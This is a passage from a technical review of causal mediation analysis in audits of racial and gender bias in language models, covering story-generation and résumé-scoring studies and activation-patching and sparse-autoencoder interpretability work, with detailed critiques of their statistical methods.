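The labels also don't account for statistical uncertainty. Three of the nine survey effects are indistinguishable from zero, so even their signs are uncertain. For Gemma 3 27B, the indirect effect on marijuana use was 0.2 points in the survey and −1.1, −0.4 and +1.0 at the three stages. Under the paper's definitions, these are two reversals and an amplification, although none of the four figures differs significantly from zero. The percentages show that the models often depart from the surveys, but they are a poor measure of how much.

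Models from the same developer were not noticeably more alike than models from different developers. Across the 27 effects, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, which come from different developers, differed by an average of 1.3 points, while the two Gemma 3 models differed by 4.5. A statistical test did not find that models in the same family were more similar than chance would predict, though with only ten models it could easily have missed a real similarity. An audit of a small model is therefore weak evidence about a larger one from the same company.

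### Gemma and marijuana use

The paper's main example is the direct effect of race on marijuana use in Gemma 3 27B's stories. In the survey, Black and Hispanic people were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use marijuana than comparable white people.

| Written by Gemma | Direct effect |
|---|---|
| Nothing (survey) | −3.8 ± 1.8 |
| Marijuana use | −1.8 ± 2.7 |
| Marijuana use, education and income | +4.3 ± 2.9 |
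| Everything | −1.0 ± 8.3 |

Plečko concludes from the third row that Gemma encodes a stereotype of minorities as heavier marijuana users. That row describes a mixed population, which pairs real combinations of race, age and sex with education, income and marijuana use generated by Gemma. When Gemma generates all of these variables, the estimate is too imprecise to show a direct effect in either direction.

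The +4.3 figure could also be a chance result, because the study estimates 270 effects in the stories. If all of them were really zero, we would expect about one to be as far from zero as +4.3, given its margin of error. But the 8.1-point difference between Gemma's figure and the survey's is much too large for chance to explain easily. The evidence that Gemma departs from the survey is therefore stronger than the evidence that the true effect in its stories is positive.

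Using invented values for people's education and income can change the direct effect of race, because race may affect the model's output more at some income levels than at others.

For the same reason, the size of each step depends on the order of replacement. Suppose that race has no direct effect in the survey, but that in a model's stories, low-income people are 10 percentage points more likely to use marijuana if they belong to a minority. Suppose also that 20% of white people have low incomes in the survey and 80% do in the stories. The direct effect is how much marijuana use would change if these white people belonged to a minority with the same incomes. Replacing the outcome mechanism first raises the direct effect from 0 to 2 points, and replacing the mediators then raises it to 8. In the opposite order, replacing the mediators changes nothing, because race has no direct effect in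 the survey's outcome mechanism, and replacing that mechanism then adds all 8 points.

Gemma's actual steps were +2.0 and +6.1, but this does not mean that its assumptions about education and income are three times as important as its assumptions about marijuana. Plečko used the only order that doesn't require a statistical model of the real data. Other orders require estimating what real people with the invented backgrounds would have done, which is difficult with several mediators.

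The prompts also differ between the stages. In the first stage, the prompt gives Gemma the person's income, and in the second, Gemma generates it. The decomposition assumes that Gemma uses income the same way in both cases. Gui and Toubia's shopping experiments give some reason to doubt this, since facts stated in the prompt sometimes received too much weight. Part of the +6.1 could therefore come from the difference in prompts.

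### Qwen and diabetes

The results for Qwen 3.5 27B are statistically stronger. In the survey, Black and Hispanic people were 3.2 percentage points more likely to have diabetes than white people. In a population generated entirely by Qwen, they were 9.7 points less likely. The direct effect fell from +5.7 to −1.8 (±1.6) and the indirect effect from +2.7 to −6.3 (±1.5).

When the prompt supplied real people's education, income, body mass index and exercise, Qwen's indirect effect was 3.2 points, close to the survey's, and its direct effect was 0.2 (±2.1). These figures are most relevant to a clinic that gives the model complete patient records. The reversed effects are more relevant to a company that uses the model to invent patients for testing software, because the software would be tested on a population with the wrong pattern of risk.

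Comparing a model with the survey measures its accuracy, not its fairness. An estimate of diabetes risk that ignores race could be too low for Black and Hispanic patients if their records leave out other causes of the disease, even though ignoring race might seem fair. In the income survey, the direct effect of being a woman includes the effect of occupation, because the mediators are only education, hours and type of employer. A model that dampened this effect would be less accurate about American incomes, but it might be preferable for creating fictional job applicants.

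### Newer models

Okanović and colleagues used the same three surveys again in October 2026 to test two newer models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B, and two older ones. The models wrote every fact about each person, and the study measured the absolute difference between the resulting effects and the reference effects. For the final outcomes, such as diabetes and salary, the average error in the direct effect was 6.5 points for Qwen3.8 and 6.0 for Gemma 4, compared with 3.1 and 8.6 for the older models.

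These averages overstate how inaccurate the models are about the United States because they include a fourth population with made-up statistics, which no model could be expected to match. Even so, there is no sign that the problem has gone away in the newer models.

In another test, the prompts included the correct percentages for each fact. Qwen3.8's average error in the overall gap fell from 5.1 points to 1.8, but its error in the direct effect fell only to 5.5, and its error in the spurious effect rose from 2.7 to 4.6. An auditor who checked only the overall gap would have missed these larger errors.

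### Separating qualifications from proxies

Race and sex affect real people's qualifications, so an audit that only swaps names can't measure the indirect effect. Yu and colleagues built PopResume to preserve these relationships. It contains 60,884 synthetic résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers aged 18 to 44.

Each applicant's sex, race, age, state and education come from census data on people employed in the occupation. Their years of experience come from a statistical model based on a long-running household survey. First names are based on national records by sex and year of birth, and surnames are based on census figures by race. A program then turns each profile into a résumé, using fixed rules and lists of fictional schools, employers and duties.

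Let $S_{bp}$ be the average score if the model treated everyone as a man, where $b$ gives the sex whose qualifications (education and experience) they have and $p$ the sex whose proxies (names and addresses) they have, with 0 for women and 1 for men. The whole indirect effect is $S_{11} - S_{00}$. There are two ways to divide it, depending on whether the qualifications or the proxies change first, so the study averages them:

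$$\text{qualification effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{10} - S_{00}) + (S_{11} - S_{01})\big],$$

$$\text{proxy effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{01} - S_{00}) + (S_{11} - S_{10})\big].$$

Suppose women's résumés score 60. They would score 66 with men's qualifications, 62 with men's names and addresses, and 72 with both. Averaged over the two orders in which the changes can be made, the qualification effect is $\tfrac{1}{2}(6 + 10) = 8$ and the proxy effect is $\tfrac{1}{2}(2 + 6) = 4$, which add up to the total difference of 12 points.

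Averaging splits the 4-point interaction equally between the two effects. In this example, the model rewards men's qualifications more when they appear with men's names, and half of that extra reward counts as a qualification effect. An employer could use the average to make its model look more defensible than a court might find it. Also reporting the range, which is 2 to 6 points for the proxy effect here, would avoid this.

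The formulas also let proxies affect qualifications. If someone's state affects their education, and education affects the score, they treat the whole path as a proxy path. An analyst who accepts any effect through education would classify this path differently.

### What the résumé audit reports

Four text models and four models that read images scored the résumés from 0 to 100. The image models received each résumé both with and without a synthetic photograph. Five occupations, three formats, two protected attributes and four models per format make 120 test cases. Yu and colleagues count an effect as present if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

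| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| A direct effect, though the résumé had no photograph and never stated the attribute | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancelled | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |
| A noticeably larger direct effect with a photograph | 8 of 20 pairs |

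Most of the effects are small. One of the 53 cases is how InternVL2, an open image model, scored construction labourers by race. The proxy effect there was 0.007 points out of 100, and the qualification effect was 0.006. With thousands of résumés per occupation, even an effect too small to change anyone's prospects can be statistically significant.

The total effects don't depend on how the study divides the mediators. For text résumés, the total effect of being a man ranged from −2.8 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, construction labourers) to +2.4 points (Mistral 7B, accountants). All four text models scored male accountants higher than female accountants, by 1.1 to 2.4 points. The models are older, so these numbers may not apply to current models.

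### A direct effect that should be zero

The first finding in the table has a problem. If a résumé doesn't state the applicant's sex, the model can respond to sex only through what is on the page. Under the published rules, sex enters only through the name, state, education and experience, and the analysis treats all four as mediators. Once the analyst fully accounts for them, along with age and race, the direct effect must be zero, even if the model infers sex from every name and uses it in scoring.

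Yu and colleagues interpret the 49 direct effects as evidence that the models inferred the attribute from things like names and then used it. The models may well be doing this, but in the paper's own diagram that effect would pass through the name and so belong to the proxy effect. If the true direct effects are zero, 95% intervals should exclude zero in about 4 of the 80 cases. They excluded it in 49, which suggests a fault in the estimation.

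The most likely fault is coarse grouping. To make its estimates stable, the study replaces the actual names with categories. It sorts first names into male-typical, female-typical and neutral, with a threshold of 75%, and by the age group they suggest. It sorts surnames by the race they suggest. It also reduces the states to four regions and seven levels of education to three. The audited model receives the full details, so it can respond to differences within a group that the analysis leaves out.

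For example, the middle education group combines associate's and bachelor's degrees. Suppose a model gives 60 points for an associate's degree and 70 for a bachelor's, and ignores everything else. If 80% of the women in this group and 60% of the men have a bachelor's degree, the women average 68 points and the men 66. Because the analysis treats the two degrees as the same level of education, it reports the 2-point difference as a direct effect of sex, even though the difference comes from qualifications. With names, the leftover effect would come from the proxies, so the direct estimate combines effects that the study was designed to separate.

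A second difficulty is that estimating the direct effect requires the average score of men with women's names and qualifications, but few men have female-typical names. Those who do are likely to have names near the 75% threshold, which are less feminine than most female-typical names. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a few unusual résumés, and the published confidence intervals don't account for the error this can cause.

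In Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's scores for accountants, the direct effect is +5.3 points in favour of men, the proxy effect is −6.2, and the qualification effect is +2.0, for a total of +1.1. It would be strange for a text model to favour men this much for their sex but penalise them even more for their names. If we move the whole direct effect to the proxies, where an effect of names belongs, the proxy effect shrinks to about −1.0. The direct and proxy estimates have opposite signs in 13 of the 20 text cases for sex.

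All six cancellations come from résumés without photographs, so they all rely on a direct effect that should be zero. Some may still be real cancellations between the two indirect effects, proxy and qualification. For example, GPT-4o-mini's scores for software developers have a direct effect of −0.9, a proxy effect of −0.8 and a qualification effect of +1.6. If the direct effect actually comes from names, men lose about 1.7 points through names and addresses and gain about 1.6 through qualifications, so the total is close to zero.

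Photographs create a direct path because the picture isn't among the mediators. The most striking case is again InternVL2 and construction labourers, where the total effect of being a man was 0.1 points without photographs and 7.2 with them. This increase is good evidence that the photographs mattered, because it doesn't depend on how the study grouped names. But the general pattern is weaker than the count of 8 pairs suggests, because in the full results for sex, the estimated direct effect became smaller in 8 of the 20 pairs when photographs were added.

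An auditor who controls the résumé generator could avoid most of these problems by generating résumés that combine women's qualifications with men's names and having the model score them. This would measure $S_{01}$ and $S_{10}$ directly, without grouping names or searching for men with typically female names.

### Errors in measuring the mediators

Grouping is one way to measure a mediator badly, and extracting it from text is another. Both tend to turn indirect effects into direct ones. Suppose unbroken years of employment, $M$, carry the entire effect of sex on a score:

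$$M = 2X + \varepsilon_M, \qquad Y = 1.5M + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The indirect effect is 3 and the direct effect is 0. Suppose the analyst has only a noisy record of $M$, with random errors unrelated to sex or the score. If a share $r$ of the variation in that record within each sex is real and the rest is error, a regression gives an indirect effect of $3r$ and a direct effect of $3(1 - r)$.

| Share of the variation that is real | Estimated indirect effect | Estimated direct effect |
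|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The total effect is always correct, but its division into direct and indirect effects is wrong, and more data make the estimates more precise without correcting that division. If the direct and indirect effects had opposite signs, the same error could hide a real direct effect instead of creating a false one.

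Plečko checked the extraction step by having a person read 140 randomly chosen story-fact pairs. In 4.9% of them, the story didn't give enough information to determine the fact. In the rest, the annotating model's answer matched the person's 96.4% of the time.

This is reassuring about the annotator's average accuracy, but less so about the comparison between groups. The 140 checks cover six facts and ten models. That is only about 23 checks per fact, too few to show whether the annotator reads stories about Black, Hispanic and white people equally well. The checks also cover only the marijuana study.

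The annotator had to choose one of the listed answers even if the story gave none, so it might have guessed based on its own associations. If 5% of stories left out marijuana use, and the annotator guessed "yes" 40 percentage points more often for minority characters, the guesses alone would add 2 points to the gap, which is more than several of the survey effects.

Okanović and colleagues later let their annotator answer that information was missing. They also told the models which facts to put in each story, then compared those facts with the ones the annotator extracted. Agreement was between 98.7% and 99.99%, depending on the model that wrote the story. This test is easier than a real audit because a model that has to include a particular income is likely to state it plainly.

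### Doubts about the populations

A causal diagram that fits the general population may not fit a sample of people in one occupation. Yu and colleagues build their applicants from people who already work as nurses, accountants and so on. If male nurses have more education than female nurses, the reason may be which men become nurses, rather than an effect of being a man on education. Part of what Yu and colleagues call an effect of sex through qualifications may therefore reflect selection into the occupation. The score gap between a company's actual applicants would be the same under either explanation, but a gap due to selection would not be an effect of sex.

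The test of addresses is also weak, because redlining worked neighbourhood by neighbourhood, while the résumés show only a state and the analysis uses only a region. A small proxy effect in this data wouldn't show that a model ignores postcodes.

Invented populations cause a different problem. If a model writes few minority characters of a certain age and education, the analyst has few to compare with similar white characters. Okanović and colleagues report an extreme example, in which Gemma 4's average error in one overall gap was 1,076 percentage points, an impossible figure. They trace it to an unstable estimate from one survey where the groups barely overlapped. A less extreme case could produce a wrong estimate that looks plausible.

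Both main audits test many effects without correcting for multiple comparisons. Yu and colleagues classify a case as having an effect only through proxies if the proxy effect is significant and the other two are not. If no model had any effects and the three estimates were independent, chance would produce about 5 such cases in 120. They found 6, and they also found 6 cases of an effect only through qualifications, where chance would again produce about 5. A non-significant effect isn't necessarily zero, so even where the proxy effect is real, it may not be the only one.

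### Testing an audit on a known bias

The best way to test an audit is to run it on a model whose bias is already known. Some audits of overall gaps do something like this. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) fine-tuned a hate-speech classifier to be worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones for one racial group. The study then tested its auditing method on about 50,000 online comments. The known accuracy gap was about 0.14, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

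Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities of four sizes to their medical triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 positions as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but with confidence intervals that included zero. The largest ranking penalty in the earlier study they were following up was 0.067 positions, so this part of their audit couldn't reliably detect an effect of the size in dispute.

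Neither test shows whether an audit can tell one path from another. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their method on models with a bias planted in a particular path, and leave this to future work. A simpler test wouldn't require training a model. A short program could score the same résumés using only education and experience, and a second program could add a penalty for women's names. The audit should find no direct or proxy effect for the first program, and a proxy effect of known size for the second.

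Okanović and colleagues come closest to such a test with a made-up population, whose direct, indirect and spurious effects they know from its equations. They had models write stories about people from this population and from the three surveys, with the facts fixed in advance, then extracted the facts and estimated the effects. For the final outcomes, the average errors were between 0.3 and 0.8 points for every type of effect. The true effects in the three surveys are unknown, so those results are compared with estimates from the same method, which could share its errors. The test also checks only whether facts are preserved when they are written into a story and extracted again, not whether the method would correctly trace a bias in a model that chose the facts itself.

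## Which parts of the model carry the effect?

Anyone with a model's weights can also apply mediation analysis inside the network. A word in the prompt then signals the protected attribute, the outcome is the probability of a particular answer, and the mediator is a component between them. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues used this method to study gender stereotypes about jobs in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020).

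The main test case was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Each of its layers contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and neurons, which process each word's activations separately. The mediator's value is the number a neuron outputs at the job title or, for an attention head, the set of weights that determine how much the head draws on each earlier word.

### "The nurse said that"

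Given the prompt "The nurse said that", the model has to predict the next word. Vig and colleagues measure its bias with a ratio:

$$y = \frac{P(\text{he} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{she} \mid \text{prompt})}.$$

In their example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so $y$ is 0.14. A model with no preference would have a ratio of 1. They then change "nurse" to "man", which raises "he" to 31.5%, lowers "she" to 2.4%, and makes the ratio 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change,

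$$\text{TE} = \frac{y_{\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1,$$

which is a little over 90.

To find how much of this passes through one neuron, they use activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from a run on another prompt. They record what the neuron outputs at "nurse" and what it outputs at "man". Running "The man said that" with the neuron held at its "nurse" value gives the direct effect, which travels through everything except that neuron. Running "The nurse said that" with the neuron set to its "man" value gives the indirect effect. With $z$ for the neuron's value,

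$$\text{NDE} = \frac{y_{\text{man},\,z_{\text{nurse}}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1, \qquad \text{NIE} = \frac{y_{\text{nurse},\,z_{\text{man}}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1.$$

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Prompt | Neuron's value from | P(he) | P(she) | Ratio | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Nurse | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | |
| Man | Man | 40% | 10% | 4 | 15 (total) |
| Man | Nurse | 30% | 15% | 2 | 7 (direct) |
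| Nurse | Man | 15% | 30% | 0.5 | 1 (indirect) |

The direct and indirect effects add up to 8, not the total effect of 15, because they multiply. The neuron doubles the ratio and the rest of the network multiplies it by 8, so together they multiply it by 16. On this scale the neuron seems to account for one-fifteenth of the effect, but on a logarithmic scale it accounts for a quarter, because it supplies one of the four doublings. Vig and colleagues found that the two effects did roughly add up to the total, which surprised them in a nonlinear model. When effects multiply, the sum will be nearly right whenever the component's own effect is small.

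In a network, an analyst can directly compute a quantity like the one in the third row, which nobody can observe for people, so the cross-world assumption isn't needed. The recanting witness isn't an obstacle either, because the analyst can send a neuron's "man" value to one later component and its "nurse" value to another in a single run. This is impossible with people, since an applicant can't both have and not have a career break.

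It's less clear how well the total effect measures stereotypes. A man is male by definition, so a competent model should predict "he" after "The man said that". A model that gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse" would have no stereotype about nurses, but with the same ratio of 13.1 after "man", its total effect would still be 12.1. If further training raised the probability of "he" after "man", the total effect would grow even if the predictions after "nurse" stayed the same. The ratio of 0.14 is therefore better evidence of a stereotype than the total effect of 90.

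### What Vig and colleagues found in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues put 169 occupations into 17 sentence templates. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 225 in the largest version, though it was 97 in the second-largest. A copy of GPT-2 small with random weights had an average total effect of 0.12, so the effect comes from training.

To study attention heads, "Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis" uses sentences from WinoBias such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". It compares the continuations "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer, before and after changing "she" to "he". The total effect on these sentences rose from 0.25 in GPT-2 small to 1.05 in the largest version, which the paper attributes to larger models absorbing more of the bias in their training text. Larger models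 may also be better at working out whom a pronoun refers to, which a model has to do before a stereotype can affect its answer.

The effect was concentrated in a few attention heads in the middle layers. Patching 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as large an effect as patching all of them. The other 134 may still have had an effect, because many heads pushed in the opposite direction and the procedure for choosing the ten favoured those that increased the effect most. The heads seemed to work largely independently, since the sum of their separate effects was within about 11% of the effect of patching them together.

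Among neurons, by contrast, the strongest effects were in the first layer and the embeddings, which are the numbers the model looks up for each word before the first layer. This follows partly from the design, because the patched neurons are all at the position of the job title. If an analyst replaced the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man", the model would in effect receive "man" as input, and the indirect effect would equal the total effect wherever the stereotype was stored. A large effect in the early layers shows where information about the word enters the network, but the association between nurses and women could still lie in later layers.

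The same doubt applies to a much more recent result. *It's How You Ask* patched each of a model's 28 layers in turn, using 1,034 pairs of prompts in which one prompt was written in a style associated with women and the other in a style associated with men. The five layers with the largest effects were all among the first eight, which the paper takes as evidence that these layers matter most. But the average effects of these five layers differed by under 3%. If a patch replaces a layer's complete output at every word, the model will give the other prompt's answer whichever layer is patched, so we would expect similar effects even if no layer were special. The paper's measure also counts any change in the output, including changes unrelated to how the model treats women.

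### What changes after debiasing

Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, used the same method to see what happens inside a model after an attempt to reduce its gender bias. They tested two treatments. Counterfactual data augmentation trains the model on text with gendered words swapped ("her study" becomes "his study"). Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, which weakens associations between words. They also trained versions of each model to detect toxic comments. The average total effects follow.

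| | No debiasing | Swapped text | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.865 | 2.046 | 1.858 |
| After training on toxic comments | 0.122 | 0.116 | 0.092 |

The treatments reduced the original model's total effect by 29% and 35%. Neurons in the first two layers, including the embeddings, changed the most. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that the harmful associations may originate there and recommend that future work focus on those layers. This finding only weakly supports the recommendation, because the method tends to find large effects in early layers regardless.

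The toxicity training produced by far the largest reduction, though it wasn't meant to remove gender bias. This may be because a model trained to classify comments gets worse at predicting pronouns, including the "she" that should follow "The woman said that". Vig and colleagues' random network, which had not been trained on English, also had a total effect of about 0.12. The two papers used different sentences, so the match is probably a coincidence, but the random network shows that a low total effect can reflect poor grammar rather than greater fairness.

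Other measures of bias gave mixed results, although both treatments appeared to work when judged by the total effect alone. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to its opposite, swapped text reduced GPT-2's score from 56.9% to 55.0%, while dropout raised it to 57.6%. On one test of associations between names and subjects such as maths and art, swapped text raised GPT-2's bias score from 0.001 to 0.933.

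Total effects are also hard to compare across studies. Vig and colleagues report 112 for GPT-2 small, and Jeoung and Diesner report 2.865 for what seems to be the same model with four templates. Jeoung and Diesner's separate figures for male and female occupations, 3.964 and 30.227, are both above their overall figure, so the overall figure can't be an ordinary average. Rocchetti and Ferrara point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Large Language Models* that these effects have no absolute scale, so researchers can use them to rank components within a study but not to tell whether one model is more biased than another.

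### Locating a patient's sex and race

Later studies applied patching to larger models and more practical tasks, especially in medicine. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model about 60 times the size of GPT-2 small. When they asked it to describe a patient with multiple sclerosis, it described a woman 94% of the time, whereas women make up about 76% of patients in American studies.

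The researchers took the activations at the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and inserted them at the end of the disease's name, one layer at a time. Layer 18, near the middle of the network, had the strongest effect. At normal strength, the inserted activations still failed to change the patient's sex in most descriptions. When the researchers doubled the strength, every patient became a man, while the descriptions otherwise changed little and remained fluent.

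Ahsan and colleagues conclude that gender is "highly localized", but the doubling is a reason for caution. If layer 18 normally carried the whole effect, its normal value should have been enough. The result shows that changing layer 18 can control the patient's sex, but other layers may also contribute when the model runs normally. A second experiment supports their conclusion better. They inserted the activations for preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, into a prompt about colon cancer without scaling them, and the share of female patients rose from 8% to 96%.

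The model described 74% of hepatitis B patients as Asian, although Asian people make up only 21% of American adults with the disease. Information about race was spread across more of the model than information about gender. Patches in layer 4 and in layers 18 to 20 both shifted the patients' race, but less reliably than the patches for gender. Patching up to eleven neighbouring layers at once worked better than patching one.

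Ahsan and colleagues then ran an audit using patching, in which they gave the model hospital summaries of 1,000 women with anxiety and asked whether each patient was at risk of depression. To study gender, they first removed gendered words from the summaries. They compared inserting a patient's sex or race as an activation with stating it in the prompt.

| Increase in "at risk" answers (percentage points) | Stated in the prompt | Inserted as an activation |
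|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 3.6 | 3.5 ± 2.2 |
| Black compared with white | 4.3 | 8.25 ± 5.8 |

The inserted race seems to have twice the effect of the stated one, though the margin of error is wide enough that the true effects could be equal. The inserted activations were also at double strength, which no stated race would produce. The first column is more relevant to a hospital that wants to know how the model will treat its patients, because the model would read their race in the text of their records. The second column is more useful as evidence that the model's internal representation of race can affect its medical judgement.

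### Learned features as mediators

A single neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret as a mediator. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one idea, such as a mention of a woman.

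Samuel Marks and colleagues used these features as mediators in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it relied heavily on gender. They estimated which features had the largest indirect effects and deleted the ones that a person judged to be about gender. The classifier then did much better on biographies where gender no longer matched the job. This is good evidence that the deleted features carried gender information that the classifier used.

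The method depends on someone understanding what a feature means. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, show that a feature's label can easily mislead. The public label for one feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B was vehicle maintenance and repairs, but in hospital records the feature responded to heart valve replacements.

Ahsan and Wallace searched for the feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white, using records that mostly don't state race. The feature they found responded to "African American", but also to cocaine, prison and gunshot wounds. To test whether it affected the model's answers, they boosted it while the model judged whether patients might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B and 80 points in Gemma 2 9B. Boosting features for white patients changed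 the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively.

The contrast between the groups is more informative than the size of the increase. When boosting a feature, Ahsan and Wallace chose the strength that produced the most "yes" answers, with a penalty for garbled text. That choice inflates the effect, so the 80-point increase is a poor measure of how much a patient's race normally affects the model's answers.

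When Gemma 2 2B described patients with cocaine abuse, deleting the feature reduced the share who were Black from 88% to 46%. The feature therefore seems to carry part of the association, although deleting it was much less successful at reducing bias in more realistic tasks. Deleting a feature also replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's approximation, which could itself change the answers. A useful control would be to run the model with the approximation but leave the feature in.

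Researchers disagree about whether learned features are the right units of analysis. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) offers the working hypothesis that most neurons are understandable and that the field misread early evidence to the contrary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. Neither work is about race or gender, but if ordinary neurons are good enough, an auditor could avoid an autoencoder's approximation errors.

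More recently, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions revealed traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the context implied them. This could help auditors find imputed attributes they hadn't thought to look for. As with Neplenbroek and colleagues' probes, auditors still have to change the activation to find out whether it affects the answer.

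### How much a patch can establish

Even a perfectly executed patch can be misleading about what a component does. Suppose two neurons are off when the input is "nurse" and on when it is "man", and the output is scored 1 for "he" and 0 for "she". The network might output "he" when either neuron is on, or only when both are.

| Run | Either neuron is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Nurse" | 0 | 0 |
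| "Man" | 1 | 1 |
| "Nurse" with one neuron switched on | 1 | 0 |
| "Man" with one neuron switched off | 1 | 0 |

If either of two neurons is enough to produce an effect, switching one on has the full effect, but switching one off changes nothing because the other is still on. If both are needed, the results are the opposite. An analyst who runs only one of these tests could therefore call the same neuron decisive or irrelevant, depending on which one. Testing the two neurons together would reveal the full effect in either case, but a network has too many combinations of neurons to test them all.

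Real networks have this kind of backup. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they deleted one attention layer from a language model, later layers partly made up for the loss, which they called the "Hydra effect". Estimates of a component's normal contribution can therefore be too low when they are based on deleting it.

The result also depends on the replacement value. Say a neuron outputs 5 for "nurse" and 7 for "man", and each unit adds one point to the model's preference for "he". Replacing the "nurse" value with the "man" value adds 2 points. Setting the neuron to zero, another common choice, subtracts 5, which would suggest that the neuron's normal activity favours "he" in a sentence about a nurse. Using twice the "man" value, as Ahsan and colleagues did with their activations, adds 9. All three figures are correct, but only the first measures how much of the change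 from "nurse" to "man" passes through the neuron.

A patch may also create a combination of activations that no real prompt would produce. In a 2023 paper, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda warned that this can create an illusion when researchers patch a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, instead of a single neuron. Suppose neuron A is 1 for "man" and 0 for "nurse", but nothing later in the network uses it. Neuron B determines the output but is 0 for both words, so changing the word doesn't change the output. Researchers then patch the direction that weights A and B equally, using its value for "man" in the "nurse" prompt. The two prompts differ along this direction because of A, and the patch makes up the difference by adding 0.5 to both neurons. This changes the output because B is now 0.5. The direction seems to carry gender to the output, but the effect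 comes from the patch activating B, which neither prompt does.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since it would also rule out explanations that seem good. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and his co-authors trained and tested their directions. This seems a fair objection to treating every patched direction as suspect. An auditor can still guard against the problem by patching the neurons separately and by checking that the total effect isn't zero. Either check would expose the mistake in the example.

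A harder problem is that two explanations can fit the same results. A model might infer that a nurse is probably a woman and therefore output "she", or it might have learned only that "she" often follows "nurse", without representing the nurse's gender at all. In either case, inserting activations from "man" would make "he" more likely. Ahsan and colleagues came close to an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. They inserted activations from "prostate" into sentences such as "The nurse was fired because", and the pronoun changed from "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences. "Prostate" rarely precedes anything about nurses, so a shared representation of maleness is the more natural explanation, although the activations were at five times their normal strength.

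*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the whole field has this problem. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper cites work showing that several methods for explaining neural networks, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It argues that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and test it against specific alternatives.

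Vig and colleagues' study holds up fairly well by that standard, because the effect wasn't concentrated in a few heads in their random network. This rules out the possibility that any network would have produced the pattern, but not other explanations of what those heads do in the trained model. In the survey of mediators discussed earlier, Mueller and colleagues complain that studies often fail to define their basic causal units, and they think the right unit depends on the purpose. An auditor can work with whole layers to find out whether a model uses race, but needs much finer units to separate race from income.

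A complete account of a model's mechanisms would settle many of these disputes, but nobody has one for a large model. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted away from trying to produce one and towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that safety work increasingly needs interpretability now, to investigate misbehaviour and to catch problems that a model's outputs and written reasoning may not reveal. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind, from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving problems directly.

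### Is the path a permitted one?

Finding a component that carries gender doesn't show whether the model uses gender acceptably. The "prostate" activations carry male gender, and a medical model needs to know that a patient with prostate cancer is male. The same activations can determine the pronoun for a nurse. Deleting this information to prevent stereotypes about nurses might also cause medical errors.

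Ahsan and Wallace's race feature is similarly mixed, responding to cocaine and prison but also to high blood pressure in pregnancy, which is more common among Black women. For this reason, they want to prevent the model from relying on race where it is irrelevant, such as when a doctor asks what a patient's own notes show about her risk, rather than remove race from the model altogether. A feature's indirect effect can't show whether race is relevant, because that depends on the medical question.

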